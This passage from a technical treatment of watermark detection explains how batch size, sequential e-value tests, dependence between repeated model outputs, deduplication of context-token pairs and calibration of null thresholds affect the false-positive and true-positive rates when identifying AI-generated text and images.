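With a fixed amount of computing power, generating more candidates per image sometimes improves detection more than collecting more images. Ten images with eight candidates each and five images with 16 each both take 80 generations, but the five images give a higher TPR. The extra candidates may not account for the whole difference, because the settings with more candidates also sort images into finer categories.

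The guarantee behind the batch test is much more pessimistic than these measurements. If d is the amount by which the mean score of watermarked images exceeds that of unwatermarked ones, solving Yossef and colleagues' two exponential bounds for N gives

N ≥ (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / (2d²),

where β is the accepted miss rate. Yossef and colleagues calculate an expected difference of 0.459 for 32 candidates under ideal scoring. With α = 1% and β = 5%, that gives 36 images, although five were enough in the experiment. An investigator who can run a pilot should plan from its results and keep the bound for cases where nothing is known about the distribution of scores.

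Batches also improved detection with a closed model. Yossef and colleagues requested eight candidates per prompt from OpenAI's GPT Image service and detected the watermark in 64.6% of single images and 98.0% of batches of five. These figures are for an FPR of 20%, which is too high to support an accusation. The experiment had only 60 unwatermarked batches, too few to measure an FPR of 1% well.

A batch size chosen by testing unedited images can be far too small for edited ones. With 32 candidates and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught nearly all batches of ten unedited images. It caught 93.3% of batches after compression, blurring and similar changes, but only 33.9% after cropping and shifting.

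Unwatermarked images in the batch similarly weaken detection. When five of ten images were unwatermarked, the TPR was 30.2%, compared with 97.3% for a batch of five watermarked images. If a share w of the sequences carries the watermark, the average signal falls to wμ, and N has to grow by a factor of about 1/w².

### When only one item exists

Sometimes the investigator has only one essay or photograph to test and cannot collect more. Cutting the item into pieces does not help. If a 60-token text is cut into six equal pieces, each has a signal of μ/√6, and pooling them gives the same score as the whole text. New outputs from the suspected model can show whether that model is watermarked, but not whether it produced this item.

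The investigator can still score the whole item instead of an excerpt, use the most efficient detector for the scheme, or accept a higher FPR if a false alarm would do little harm. If the expected TPR remains low, a negative result is inconclusive.

Operators who expect to judge items individually need a watermark with a larger μ. Yossef and colleagues also tested three methods that alter the image-generation process: Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and SEAL. All three detected every unedited image on its own at an FPR of 1%. They require access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed service don't have.

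Searching a long document for its most suspicious passage requires a higher threshold than testing a passage chosen in advance. In *Detecting Is Not Counting*, Chen (2026) studied a method that gives a lower bound on how many tokens in a passage match the output of an AI writing assistant. On documents from human sources, Chen picked the passage with the highest count and applied a bound designed for a passage fixed in advance. The bound was too high in 56% of documents in one test and 71% in another. Chen's alternative, CountScan, covers every passage at once, and its bound was too high in at most 0.2%. CountScan raises the threshold for the logarithm of the evidence from ln(1/α) to ln(T/α), where T is the number of scored tokens. For 1,000 tokens and α = 1%, the threshold rises from 4.6 to 11.5.

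### Why repeated looks raise the false-positive rate

With a fixed N, the investigator collects every planned sequence even if the first few already provide enough evidence. Scoring sequences as they arrive and stopping once the evidence suffices would require fewer sequences, but the ordinary threshold is not valid for this procedure because each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive.

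Under the null, the pooled scores after N sequences and after a larger number M have a correlation of √(N/M). The scores after 16 and 17 sequences have a correlation of 0.97, so the second test adds little risk of a false positive. But the scores after 16 and 1,600 sequences have a correlation of only 0.1, so at a threshold of 2.33 the later test has an almost independent 1% chance of a false positive. Because widely spaced tests are nearly independent, endless testing eventually crosses any fixed threshold. With a threshold of 2.33 and a test after every sequence, the FPR is about 5% by the 16th sequence and about 10% by the 100th.

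### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. After each sequence, the investigator calculates how many times more probable the scores so far are with the watermark than without it. For normal scores with standard deviation 1, this likelihood ratio after n sequences is

L = exp(μ(z₁ + … + z_n) − nμ²/2).

The investigator declares the source watermarked when L reaches (1−β)/α, declares it unwatermarked when L falls to β/(1−α), and otherwise collects another sequence. For α = 1% and β = 5%, the two limits are 95 and 0.051. At μ = 1, the investigator stops when the sum of the scores reaches n/2 + 4.55 or falls to n/2 − 2.99. To declare the source watermarked after a single sequence, the investigator would need a z-score of 5.05.

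Each watermarked sequence raises ln L by μ²/2 on average, which is 0.5 here. When the source is watermarked, ln L ends at ln 95 = 4.55 in 95% of cases and at −2.99 in the other 5%, so its average final value is 4.18. Dividing by 0.5 gives an average of 8.4 sequences. The same calculation gives 5.8 for an unwatermarked source. The fixed test needs 16 sequences in both cases. The real averages are slightly higher than these figures, which use Wald's approximation, because the last score usually pushes L past the limit.

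The test saves sequences only on average, and an unlucky run can take more than 16. The test also depends on the planned μ. If the investigator plans for μ = 1 but the real signal is 0.5, ln L drifts neither up nor down, and the test detects only about 40% of such sources. The fixed test with 16 sequences detects 37%.

An investigator who doesn't know μ can average the likelihood over a range of plausible values. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) takes this approach token by token, with weights chosen in advance. The running product of its ratios is a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under the weighted alternatives divided by its probability under the null.

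### E-values and stopping at any time

Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-value, which is any non-negative score whose mean under the null is at most 1. An e-value is like the payout of a fair 1-euro bet, which averages 1 euro. Multiplying the e-values of successive tokens or sequences is like staking all the winnings again each time. As long as each new e-value has a null mean of at most 1 given everything before it, no stopping rule can raise the expected product above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability under the null that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For an FPR of 1%, the investigator can therefore check after every token and stop as soon as the product reaches 100.

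Su and colleagues build e-values for the Gumbel-max watermark from the number u of each token. One simple choice is

e = 1 + λ(−ln(1−u) − 1),

with λ between 0 and 1. The term −ln(1−u) is the token's usual score and has mean 1 under the null, so e has mean 1 too. With λ = 0.25, a token with u = 0.9 multiplies the evidence by 1.33, and one with u = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.78. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) develops a version that needs no stored history of earlier scores.

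Su and colleagues also prove that, for a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities intact, the average evidence gained per token, measured as the increase in the logarithm, cannot exceed the entropy of the next-token distribution. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so reaching ln 100 = 4.6 takes at least about seven such choices on average. A detector that uses only u, without the model's probabilities, gains at most 0.19 per choice and needs about 24 choices.

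Being free to stop at any time lowers the TPR. If the investigator can collect at most 16 sequences with μ = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio with a threshold of 100, the TPR is about 85%, compared with 95% for the fixed test. Part of this loss is unnecessary. The threshold of 100 has to be safe for every possible e-value, so it is stricter than this example requires, and the real FPR is only about 0.5%.

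Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, recover some of that loss. They run the same procedure on many sets of null data, record the highest value each run reaches before a fixed end point, and set the threshold from those maxima. At an FPR of 1% with 999 null runs, the threshold is the 990th smallest maximum. In the example with 16 sequences, it would be about 50 instead of 100, which would raise the TPR to about 89%. The investigator has to fix the maximum number of sequences in advance and needs suitable null data. Ding and colleagues applied the method to an existing watermark detector and found that it can improve detection without changing the e-values.

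### Choosing which source to read next

E-values remain valid even if the investigator uses earlier results to decide where to look next. This helps when there are many suspected sources and the budget is limited. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, tested the idea on texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open language model. They prepared five pools of 1,000 texts each, with a Gumbel-max watermark in one in five texts. Each run used 500 texts from one pool. At each step, the detector selected a text and read one token from it.

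The method tracks the average growth of each text's log evidence. Before each step, it draws a random number around that average for every text it has not yet flagged, with a wider spread for texts it has read less. It then reads the next token of the text with the highest draw. As a result, it spends most of its steps on texts whose evidence is growing quickly, but it can still return to a text whose evidence grew slowly at first.

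The experiment controlled the false discovery rate (the expected share of flagged texts that are unwatermarked) rather than the FPR, with a target of 10%. With 100 watermarked texts among 500, a detector that found all of them could also flag 11 of the 400 unwatermarked texts, an FPR of about 2.8%. The evidence needed to flag a text depends on how many others qualify with it. A text flagged alone needs an e-value of 5,000, but 100 texts flagged together need only 50 each.

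Over 500 runs, Lin and colleagues' randomized method found many more watermarked texts than random reading did with the same number of tokens. A greedy rule that always reads the unflagged text with the strongest evidence did better at first because it quickly flagged the obvious cases. The randomized method overtook it as reading continued because it used more tokens on the difficult texts. The greedy rule therefore suits an investigator who needs a few clear cases and can read only a small number of tokens, while the randomized method is better for finding nearly all the watermarked texts.

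Both rules need more samples when the signal is weak. Lin and colleagues study adaptive methods that must find every watermarked source while controlling false discoveries at all times. They prove that, at strict error rates, any such method needs at least on the order of ln(1/α)/D samples from each watermarked source, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the watermarked scores from the null. For normal scores, D is μ²/2, so halving the signal still quadruples the number of samples needed.

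## Collecting sequences that are independent

The sample sizes above apply to independent sequences, but a hundred texts from separate requests may be far from independent. If every text contains the same phrase, that phrase gets the same pseudorandom numbers each time, so the pooled score counts one lucky or unlucky draw a hundred times.

### How separate outputs share evidence

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the SynthID-Text watermark for the company's Claude models. If all customers share one key, a phrase gets the same values in anyone's text.

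Under plain Gumbel-max sampling with a fixed key, repeating a prompt only collects the same evidence again. Every response starts from the same context, and the same key and probabilities always give the same token, so the next context is also the same, and so on. As Sander and colleagues point out, a fixed prompt and key always produce the same text, so sending the prompt a hundred times yields a hundred copies of one sequence.

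Answers to different prompts can still share stock phrases. Suppose every answer contains the six tokens "Thank you for your question about" and the context is three tokens long. Each of the last three tokens then follows the same context in every answer, so it gets the same score each time. Copied text causes the same repetition on a larger scale. Summaries may quote the same article, web pages may carry the same licence notice, and records of an agent's actions may open with the same tool output.

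Images can differ in every pixel and still not provide independent evidence of a watermark. The scheme of Yossef and colleagues scores broad categories of image content, so ten pictures of the same beach may all fall into one category and get the same score.

### Null dependence and watermarked dependence

Under the null, the only randomness comes from the key, so two tokens with different contexts get independent values whatever the texts are about. Two unwatermarked essays on the same subject therefore have independent scores if they use different words. Only exact repeats of a pair (a context and its next token) create dependence.

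The size of the correlation follows directly. Suppose two texts have T scored tokens each and share s pairs, with no repeats inside either text. Each shared pair contributes the same amount to both scores, and the rest of the contributions are independent, so the correlation between the z-scores is

ρ = s / T.

A six-token phrase in every 60-token text gives three shared pairs, and so a ρ of 0.05.

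Watermarked outputs depend on each other in more ways. The generator uses the shared values to choose tokens, so two responses that reach the same context tend to continue in the same way and then share further contexts. A shared prompt also makes responses dependent. If it asks for a list of dates, for example, all the responses will have low entropy and a weak signal.

Dependence among watermarked outputs affects the true positive rate but not the false positive rate. Dependence among unwatermarked outputs is more dangerous because it can lead to a false accusation. An investigator therefore has to check for it on unwatermarked sequences that are as repetitive as the suspect ones.

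### The variance factor

Suppose each of N z-scores has variance 1 under the null and every pair of scores has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is the sum of the N variances and the N(N−1) covariances:

Var(z₁ + … + z_N) = N + N(N−1)ρ.

The pooled score is this sum divided by √N, so its variance is

1 + (N−1)ρ.

If the correlations differ, the formula holds with ρ as their average over all pairs. Dividing N by the variance factor gives the effective number of sequences, the number of independent sequences that would provide as much evidence.

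With N = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and the effective number of sequences is 100/5.95, or about 17. The pooled score has a standard deviation of √5.95 = 2.44 under the null. An uncorrected threshold of 2.33 is therefore 0.95 standard deviations above zero, and about 17% of unwatermarked batches exceed it.

To bring the FPR back to 1%, the investigator has to raise the threshold to 2.33 × 2.44 = 5.67. With μ = 0.5, the mean pooled score is 5, which would give a TPR above 99% if the sequences were independent. If the watermarked scores are correlated to the same degree, the TPR at the corrected threshold is Φ((5 − 5.67)/2.44), or about 39%.

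Much smaller correlations already matter at this batch size, as these figures for N = 100 and μ = 0.5 show:

| ρ | Variance factor | Effective number | FPR at an uncorrected 1% threshold | TPR at a corrected 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | 1.10 | 91 | 1.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 50 | 5% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 17 | 17% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 31% | 11% |

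Collecting more sequences helps less and less. Measured in its own standard deviations, the mean pooled score is

μ√N / √(1 + (N−1)ρ),

which rises with N but never exceeds μ/√ρ. For μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05 the ceiling is 2.24, below even the ordinary threshold of 2.33, so the TPR stays under 47% with any number of sequences. In other words, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

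The ceiling also changes the sample-size formula. If a test needs m independent sequences, it needs

N = m(1−ρ) / (1−mρ)

correlated ones, and no number is enough once mρ reaches 1. For μ = 0.5, an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 95%, m is about 63. A correlation of 0.01 raises the requirement to about 170, and a correlation of 0.015 raises it to more than 1,100.

The 17% error rate is an average over keys, and an operator usually has only one. Suppose the green-list detector has half the vocabulary green and every 60-token text contains three shared tokens. For one key in eight, all three shared tokens are green, and the uncorrected test flags 94% of unwatermarked batches. For three keys in eight, two of them are green and the test flags 14%. For the remaining keys it flags almost none. An operator with a key from the first group would wrongly flag the same unwatermarked source nearly every time,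 and repeating the test on a fresh batch would seem to confirm the result.

### Ten responses to one request

*SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly watermarked outputs can depend on each other in practice. The paper examines applications that request several responses to one prompt and treat agreement among them as a sign that the answer is right. This method relies on the responses being independent.

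The software was vLLM, an engine for running language models. According to its documentation, a request can ask for several outputs at once, and the engine applies its configured watermark unless the request turns it off. Guo and colleagues used the default watermark of version 0.30, a Gumbel-max scheme with one key and a context of the last four tokens of the response. If a context recurs within a response, vLLM samples the next token with true randomness, but it does not check for contexts that recur across responses.

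Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for ten responses to each of 600 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 600 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and repeated the experiment with three keys. When asked for short trivia answers, the model gave ten identical responses 99.9% of the time with the watermark and 36% of the time without it. For a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the watermark raised the rate from 5% to 99.6%.

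Without the watermark, the share of responses that gave the majority answer predicted well whether that answer was correct, with an AUC of 0.83. With the watermark, the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 57.1% to 54.7%.

Short answers are identical because all ten responses start from the same empty context and rarely reach a repeated context before they end. Longer responses can diverge at a repeated context, but templates can make them share pseudorandom numbers again. Suppose every response contains "The answer is" or the same JSON field name just before its answer. If that run of tokens is at least as long as the context, the model samples the answer in every response with the same pseudorandom numbers, whatever came earlier. Guo and colleagues call such a run a template funnel.

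In a simulation to check the mechanism, each response had 12 random tokens, followed by a fixed template and an answer drawn from three options. With a four-token context, a three-token template increased agreement between answers by only about 1% of the largest possible increase. A four-token template made the answers agree every time.

Funnels also explain why several simple remedies failed. The table gives the share of requests for which the ten responses were identical:

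| Watermark setting | Trivia, short answer | Trivia, JSON | Mathematics, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Default | 99.9% | 99% | 23% |
| Also skips contexts that overlap the prompt | 36% | 91% | 3% |
| Default, with a random string in each prompt | 81% | 42% | 4% |
| Two keys, second used for 10% of tokens | 69% | 12% | 0% |
| Two keys, each used for half the tokens | 59% | 4% | 0% |

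Skipping contexts that overlap the prompt makes the first few tokens truly random. This is enough for short answers, but a JSON template later in the response undoes most of the benefit. A random string in the prompt changes the model's probabilities slightly but is never part of the four-token context. The two-key settings come from Sander and colleagues' scheme, which picks one of two keys at random for each token to restore variety. Two responses at the same context still use the same key 82% of the time if the second key is picked 10% of the time, and 50% of the time if both keys are equally likely.

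Longer contexts weaken the effect without removing it. When Guo and colleagues asked for reasoning before the trivia answer, with a one-token answer marker, the excess agreement was 44% for a two-token context, 28% for four tokens and 9% for eight. The answer often appeared in the reasoning, after phrases that the responses shared.

### From votes to pooled scores

Guo and colleagues derive a variance factor that looks like the one above, but it concerns votes on answers. Let r be the probability that two responses reach the answer with the same new context, and κ the probability that they then use the same pseudorandom numbers. For K responses, the variance of the share of votes for a given answer grows by the factor

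1 + (K−1)rκ.

The product rκ is the correlation between two votes. It is a poor guide to the correlation between two z-scores, because a vote depends on one decision while a z-score adds up evidence from every scored token. If ten responses always agree on the answer but word it differently, they might share only three of their 60 scored pairs. These ten responses count as one in the vote. In the pooled score, their correlation of 0.05 gives a factor of 1.45 under the null, so they count as about seven independent responses.

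Identical responses, by contrast, have equal z-scores, so ρ is 1, the factor is 10 and the effective number is 1. Pooling ten copies multiplies one z-score by √10 without adding evidence. If an unwatermarked source produces the copies, an uncorrected threshold of 2.33 flags about 23% of its batches. The unwatermarked model did give ten identical answers to 36% of the short trivia questions.

The study also provides direct evidence of dependence under the null. Unwatermarked responses that followed the same template shared keyed contexts, so their scores shifted together for any given key. On the mathematics problems, a threshold with a nominal FPR of 1% flagged between 0.28% and 6.68% of individual unwatermarked responses, depending on the scheme, format and key.

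Pooling would amplify the effect of such a shift. If the highest figure is due entirely to a change in the mean, the scores averaged about 0.83 instead of 0. The pooled score for ten responses would then average 2.6, and the test would flag about 61% of unwatermarked batches. Guo and colleagues dealt with the shift by setting a separate threshold for each model, task and key from 5,000 or 6,000 unwatermarked responses.

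### What independent responses cost the detector

An operator can make the responses to one request exactly independent, but each method makes a single response harder to detect.

One method gives each of the ten responses its own key. Because the key used for a given text is unknown at detection, the detector tests all ten and must correct for ten chances of a false positive. At an overall FPR of 1%, the threshold for each key rises from 2.33 to 3.09. Testing also took ten times as long in Guo and colleagues' measurements.

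The other method keeps one key and a shared history of contexts. The first response to reach a context gets the watermark there, and any that reach it later are sampled with true randomness at that point. Since responses to the same prompt share many phrases, only 53% of the scored positions in the JSON mathematics responses carried the watermark.

Guo and colleagues propose SOLO, which keeps the shared history but makes each context more distinctive. The context consists of the last two tokens and two "anchor" tokens from further back, one from the ten tokens before those two and one from the 20 before those ten. A hash function selects the anchors by content, so inserting or deleting a word usually leaves them unchanged. SOLO raises the share of watermarked positions to 68%.

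These are the TPRs for single responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mathematics problems, at an FPR of 1%:

| Method | Responses independent? | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | No | 30.6% | 51.6% |
| Ten separate keys | Yes | 16.2% | 33.1% |
| Shared history, four-token context | Yes | 15.6% | 28.6% |
| SOLO | Yes | 21.9% | 37.1% |

Across 26 combinations of five models and several tasks, SOLO detected significantly more responses than separate keys did in 21 and more than the four-token history did in 20. Its advantage is larger when a request has fewer responses. With four responses instead of ten, 82% of positions carried the watermark in the JSON task and the TPR rose to 44.8%.

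If only a share ω of positions carries the watermark, a pooled test needs 1/ω² times as many sequences, as it does for batches that are only partly watermarked. This factor is 3.6 for the four-token history and 2.2 for SOLO. Both figures are probably too high, because the contexts that appear in several responses tend to be stock phrases with little entropy. An operator who has all the responses to a request can also work out which one was watermarked at each context and score only those positions, which reduces the factors to 1/ω, or 1.9 and 1.5.

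If the texts use separate keys and the investigator knows which key each text used, pooling works as usual. An investigator who does not know this and adds up each text's scores for all ten keys gets a signal of only μ/√10 per text, and needs ten times as many texts.

### Guarantees for repeated queries

Many watermarks are proven to be distortion-free, but this does not rule out ten identical answers. Yossef and colleagues define the term to mean that a single output has the same distribution as an unwatermarked one when averaged over all keys. The distribution may be quite different for one fixed key, and the definition does not cover how two outputs are related. The vLLM watermark, for example, meets the definition for each response but still returns copies.

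Guo and colleagues use a stronger condition, which requires K responses, averaged over keys, to be jointly distributed like K independent draws from the unwatermarked model. Separate keys, a shared history and SOLO all satisfy it, but only for responses within a single request. Separate requests use the same provider key and start with empty histories, so the same contexts can recur across them. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover responses that an investigator collects by sending the same prompt in a hundred separate requests.

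Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, address a different problem with repeated queries. Earlier proofs that a watermark survives editing covered only one text produced from one prompt, but real users revise their prompts in response to earlier outputs and assemble a text from the whole conversation. Cohen and colleagues call this adaptive prompting and define a watermark as robust to it if the detector still recognises any text that closely matches enough blocks of the model's outputs.

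They prove that an existing scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir has this property. However, a proof for one prompt does not automatically extend to many. They claimed in an earlier version of their paper that it did for certain schemes, but withdrew the claim.

The guarantee means that text assembled from many queries can remain detectable. It doesn't specify how correlated the scores of separate outputs are, so an investigator cannot use it to justify the square-root rule.

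### Varying the prompts

The simplest precaution is to request one response to each of many different prompts. Suppose responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3 and responses to different prompts are independent. With m responses per prompt, the variance factor is 1 + (m−1) × 0.3. A hundred sequences from ten prompts therefore provide as much evidence as 27 independent ones, compared with 77 if they come from 50 prompts and the full hundred if they come from 100. Ten prompts could never provide as much evidence as more than about 33 independent sequences, however many responses the investigator requested.

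The prompts should differ in subject and in the form of answer they ask for. Adding a random string to the end of a prompt is not enough to make the sequences independent, as the vLLM experiments showed, and a shared JSON format can make the answers converge on similar text whatever the question. Free prose in several styles avoids most templates and usually has higher entropy.

Varied prompts take time to write, and they make the signal vary more between sequences, so the pilot sample has to contain the same mix of prompts. Investigators who test found material cannot choose the prompts, but they can take texts from different authors, dates and subjects instead of a run of similar pages.

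### Deduplication across the whole set

The detector can also remove exact repeats after the texts have been collected. It keeps a list of every context-token pair it has scored in any text and skips pairs already on the list. Sander and colleagues did this across all their texts when testing whether a trained model had inherited a watermark. Removing repeats only within each text would still count phrases that different texts share more than once.

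Deduplication is far better than raising the threshold when a few phrases cause the correlation. In the example with 100 texts of 60 tokens, three pairs occur in every text. Counting each pair once removes 297 of the 6,000 scored tokens. If the removed tokens had an average signal, the mean pooled score falls from 5 to 4.87. The threshold can stay at 2.33, and the TPR is 99.5%, compared with 39% at the raised threshold.

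The difference is so large because the repeated tokens supply only 5% of the signal but most of the noise, since each one enters the ordinary sum a hundred times with the same value. Counting each repeated token only once also removes the ceiling of μ/√ρ, so further texts help in proportion to the new pairs they contain.

Deduplication removes tokens, sometimes nearly all of them. Ten identical answers shrink to one because the copies add no evidence. Paraphrases keep most of their tokens because they produce new pairs. The scores of watermarked texts may still be correlated after deduplication, since a prompt that gives a weak watermark signal does so in every text it generates. Estimating the TPR therefore still requires a pilot.

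The method also requires a score for each token, so it would not work with a detection service that returned only one number per text. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would offer a detection service for Claude but had not settled the details.

### One score per group of related sequences

If only whole-sequence scores are available, the investigator can treat all the responses to one prompt as a single unit. The simplest way is to pick one response per prompt at random. To use every response, the investigator can instead average the z-scores for each prompt and test whether these averages are above zero. A prompt with 50 responses then counts the same as one with five.

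As in Meng and colleagues' t-test for agents, the investigator doesn't need to know the correlation within a prompt, but the sample is smaller. A t-test has to estimate the spread of the averages from the data, which at an FPR of 1% raises the threshold from 2.33 to 2.82 with ten prompts and to 3.75 with five.

Grouping by prompt deals only with dependence within groups. If the answers to every prompt contain the same disclaimer, its tokens shift all the group averages in the same direction, so the averages can agree closely and still all be too high. Related prompts should therefore go into one group, and groups that share a template need deduplication or a correction for the remaining correlation.

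### Estimating the correlation

The investigator can estimate ρ by collecting several unwatermarked batches in the same way as the batch under test. If the pooled scores of batches of N sequences have variance V around zero, then

ρ = (V − 1) / (N − 1).

A variance of 5.95 with N = 100 gives a ρ of 0.05. This estimate is imprecise unless there are many batches. With 20 batches, which take 2,000 sequences, and independent pooled scores, 95% of estimates would fall between about 0.02 and 0.09. The batches have to be new because groups resampled from a single pool can hide the dependence.

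Even new batches are a poor test of independence if the investigator scores them all with the same key. A phrase that appears in every text then adds the same amount to every pooled score. This shifts the mean score but does not increase the variance between batches, so measuring that variance would miss the shift.

An operator who can run the detector with other keys can estimate the variance factor more precisely and without new sequences. Scoring the same batch with 1,000 random wrong keys takes computing time, but it produces 1,000 pooled scores under the null, and their variance estimates the factor directly. For roughly normal scores, the estimate is usually within 9% of the true factor. The method works on the suspect batch itself, even if it is watermarked, because its text is independent of the wrong keys.

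To predict the TPR, the investigator needs to know the correlation among watermarked scores. Estimating it requires repeated batches from the watermarked model, preferably with a new key for each batch, because scores computed with wrong keys don't show this correlation. If that is impractical, the investigator can assume a larger correlation than expected and use a bigger sample.

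## Setting a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate

Even with fully independent sequences, a test can have the wrong FPR. Pooling multiplies a bias in the null scores by √N, whereas an error in their spread does the same harm at every N. These are the real FPRs of a test with a threshold of 2.33, which should flag 1% of unwatermarked batches:

| Null scores of single sequences | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 1,000 |
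|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.02, standard deviation 1 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Mean 0.1, standard deviation 1 | 1.3% | 9% | 37% | 80% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.33 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

An unwatermarked source with a bias of 0.1 produces the same pooled scores as a watermarked source with μ = 0.1, so collecting more sequences strengthens the false evidence of a watermark. A standard deviation of 1.33 instead of 1 raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor at strict thresholds. For example, a test with a nominal rate of one in a million would flag about 180 in a million.

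Averaging the scores of unwatermarked texts is a more sensitive way to find a small bias than counting false positives among single sequences. Counting takes several thousand texts to tell an FPR of 1.3% from one of 1%. The mean of 400 scores has a standard error of 0.05, so a bias of 0.1 shifts it by two standard errors.

### Random keys and fixed keys

An FPR of 1% can mean that 1% of randomly drawn keys would flag a given text (random-key validity) or that the key in use flags 1% of the texts from a given source (fixed-key validity). Proofs about watermark detectors usually concern random keys, but a deployed detector checks a person's essay with one fixed key.

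Suppose half the vocabulary is green and every text from a source has 100 scored tokens, one of which is always the same token in the same context. That token is green under half of all keys, where it adds 0.1 to every z-score, and red under the rest, where it subtracts 0.1. The test flags 1.3% of single texts with a key of the first kind and 0.7% with a key of the second, so the average over keys is the expected 1%. When texts are pooled in batches of 100, however, the test flags 9% of batches with a key of the first kind and almost none with a key of the second.

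The size of such biases depends on the correlation between sequences. If two texts from the source have an average correlation of ρ over random keys, the mean score under one key has a standard deviation of √ρ across keys. Even a correlation of 0.01 therefore typically produces biases of about 0.1. In this example, scoring each pair of context and token only once in the whole batch reduces the shared token's effect on the pooled score of 100 texts from 1 to 0.01.

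Deduplication cannot help when the watermark scores something broader than exact phrases. In the image scheme that scores categories of content, a key may give beaches high scores, in which case every unwatermarked beach picture also scores high. The only way to measure this bias is to score unwatermarked images of the same kind with the key in use.

### Repetition within a text

Repeated phrases also distort the score of a single text. Fernandez and colleagues ran a million tests on Wikipedia passages, whereas earlier studies had checked false-positive rates on only about 500 unwatermarked texts. One unwatermarked passage had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ under the green-list detector because the same line-break tokens kept recurring. Longer contexts repeat less often, so using them brought the error rates closer to their nominal values, but reliable p-values would have needed contexts of far more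 than eight tokens.

They tried two rules for skipping repeats. One skips a token if its context has appeared before, and the other only if the context and the token have appeared together. The second rule keeps more tokens and so detects more watermarked text. Together with exact null distributions, it corrected the false-positive rates at every context length tested except zero, where the rate stayed slightly too high.

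How much the spread grows depends on how often each pair recurs. Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, derive this for a watermark that works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that models with different tokenizers can share one detector. The key and up to eight preceding bytes give each byte a number u between 0 and 1. If a text has m distinct pairs of context and byte, and ū is the average of their numbers, the score is

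z = √(12m) (ū − 1/2).

For a fixed text and a random key, the m numbers are independent and uniform, so z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exactly. The sum of the numbers follows the Irwin–Hall distribution, which gives an exact threshold for any length.

Now suppose the detector counts every occurrence and treats them all as independent. If pair i occurs Aᵢ times and the text has n occurrences in total, the variance of z becomes

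(A₁² + A₂² + … + A_m²) / n.

If 100 scored bytes include one pair that occurs ten times and 90 pairs that occur once, the score has a variance of (100 + 90)/100 = 1.9, or a standard deviation of 1.38. Dividing the score by 1.38 would bring the standard deviation back to 1, but it would also weaken detection. If the watermark raises every pair's number equally, the mean z-score would be 24% lower than when the detector counts each pair once.

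Wang and Li measured both versions on human text with five keys, using the first 400 characters of each of 1,000 or 1,500 documents per collection. If the scores followed a normal curve, 2.3% of them would be above 2.

| Human text | Standard deviation, each pair once | Standard deviation, every occurrence | Scores above 2, each pair once | Scores above 2, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
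| English web pages | 0.99 | 1.03 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Answers to questions | 1.01 | 1.05 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| German web pages | 0.98 | 1.14 | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Chinese web pages | 0.98 | 1.33 | 1.9% | 5.1% |

The Chinese pages show why the average spread of scores is not enough to set a strict threshold. When the detector counted every occurrence, 0.48% of the pages scored above 4, compared with 0.003% in theory. Even a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.33 would put only 0.13% above 4. A minority of very repetitive pages probably accounts for the rest.

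With each pair counted once, these results are good evidence for testing one text at a time but much weaker evidence for pooling. The mean scores ranged from −0.016 to 0.025. The highest, for Wikipedia, has a standard error of about 0.014, so it is compatible with no bias but also with a bias of 0.05, which would raise the FPR to 9% at N = 400. Wang and Li also combined the five keys in each figure, so a positive bias under one key could have cancelled a negative one under another.

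### Which scores count as independent

Counting each pair once works for the detectors described so far, but not for every watermark. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, work out what a detector may treat as independent when contexts repeat. A pseudorandom collision occurs when two positions in a text have the same context and so receive the same pseudorandom values. Human writing contains collisions too, because people repeat phrases, as Antony does in *Julius Caesar* when he keeps telling the crowd that Brutus is an honourable man.

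The method groups a text's scores into minimal units, the smallest groups that are independent of each other. In the Gumbel-max scheme, each candidate token has its own random number, so different tokens after the same context have independent scores. A minimal unit therefore contains only exact repeats of the same context and token. All the scores in a unit are equal, so keeping only one loses little.

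The inverse-transform watermark shuffles the vocabulary at each position, draws a single random number, and uses both to pick the token. Two positions with the same context share the shuffle and the number, so their scores depend on each other even if the tokens differ. For this watermark, the minimal unit is the whole group of positions with the same context, and the detector needs a joint score for the group. An investigator who deletes only exact repeats would still treat some dependent scores as independent.

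Cai and colleagues tested the idea on simulated sequences in which 15% to 20% of the material was repeated. At a nominal FPR of 1%, detectors that counted the repeats flagged about 3% of unwatermarked sequences. Removing the repeats brought the rate back to about 1%, and the detectors missed at most slightly more watermarked sequences than before. On 2,000 human-written news texts without repeats, most of the measured rates lay between 0.6% and 1.4%. Chance alone would produce about that range with 2,000 texts, so the experiment supports a threshold of 1% but is too small to test one of 0.01%.

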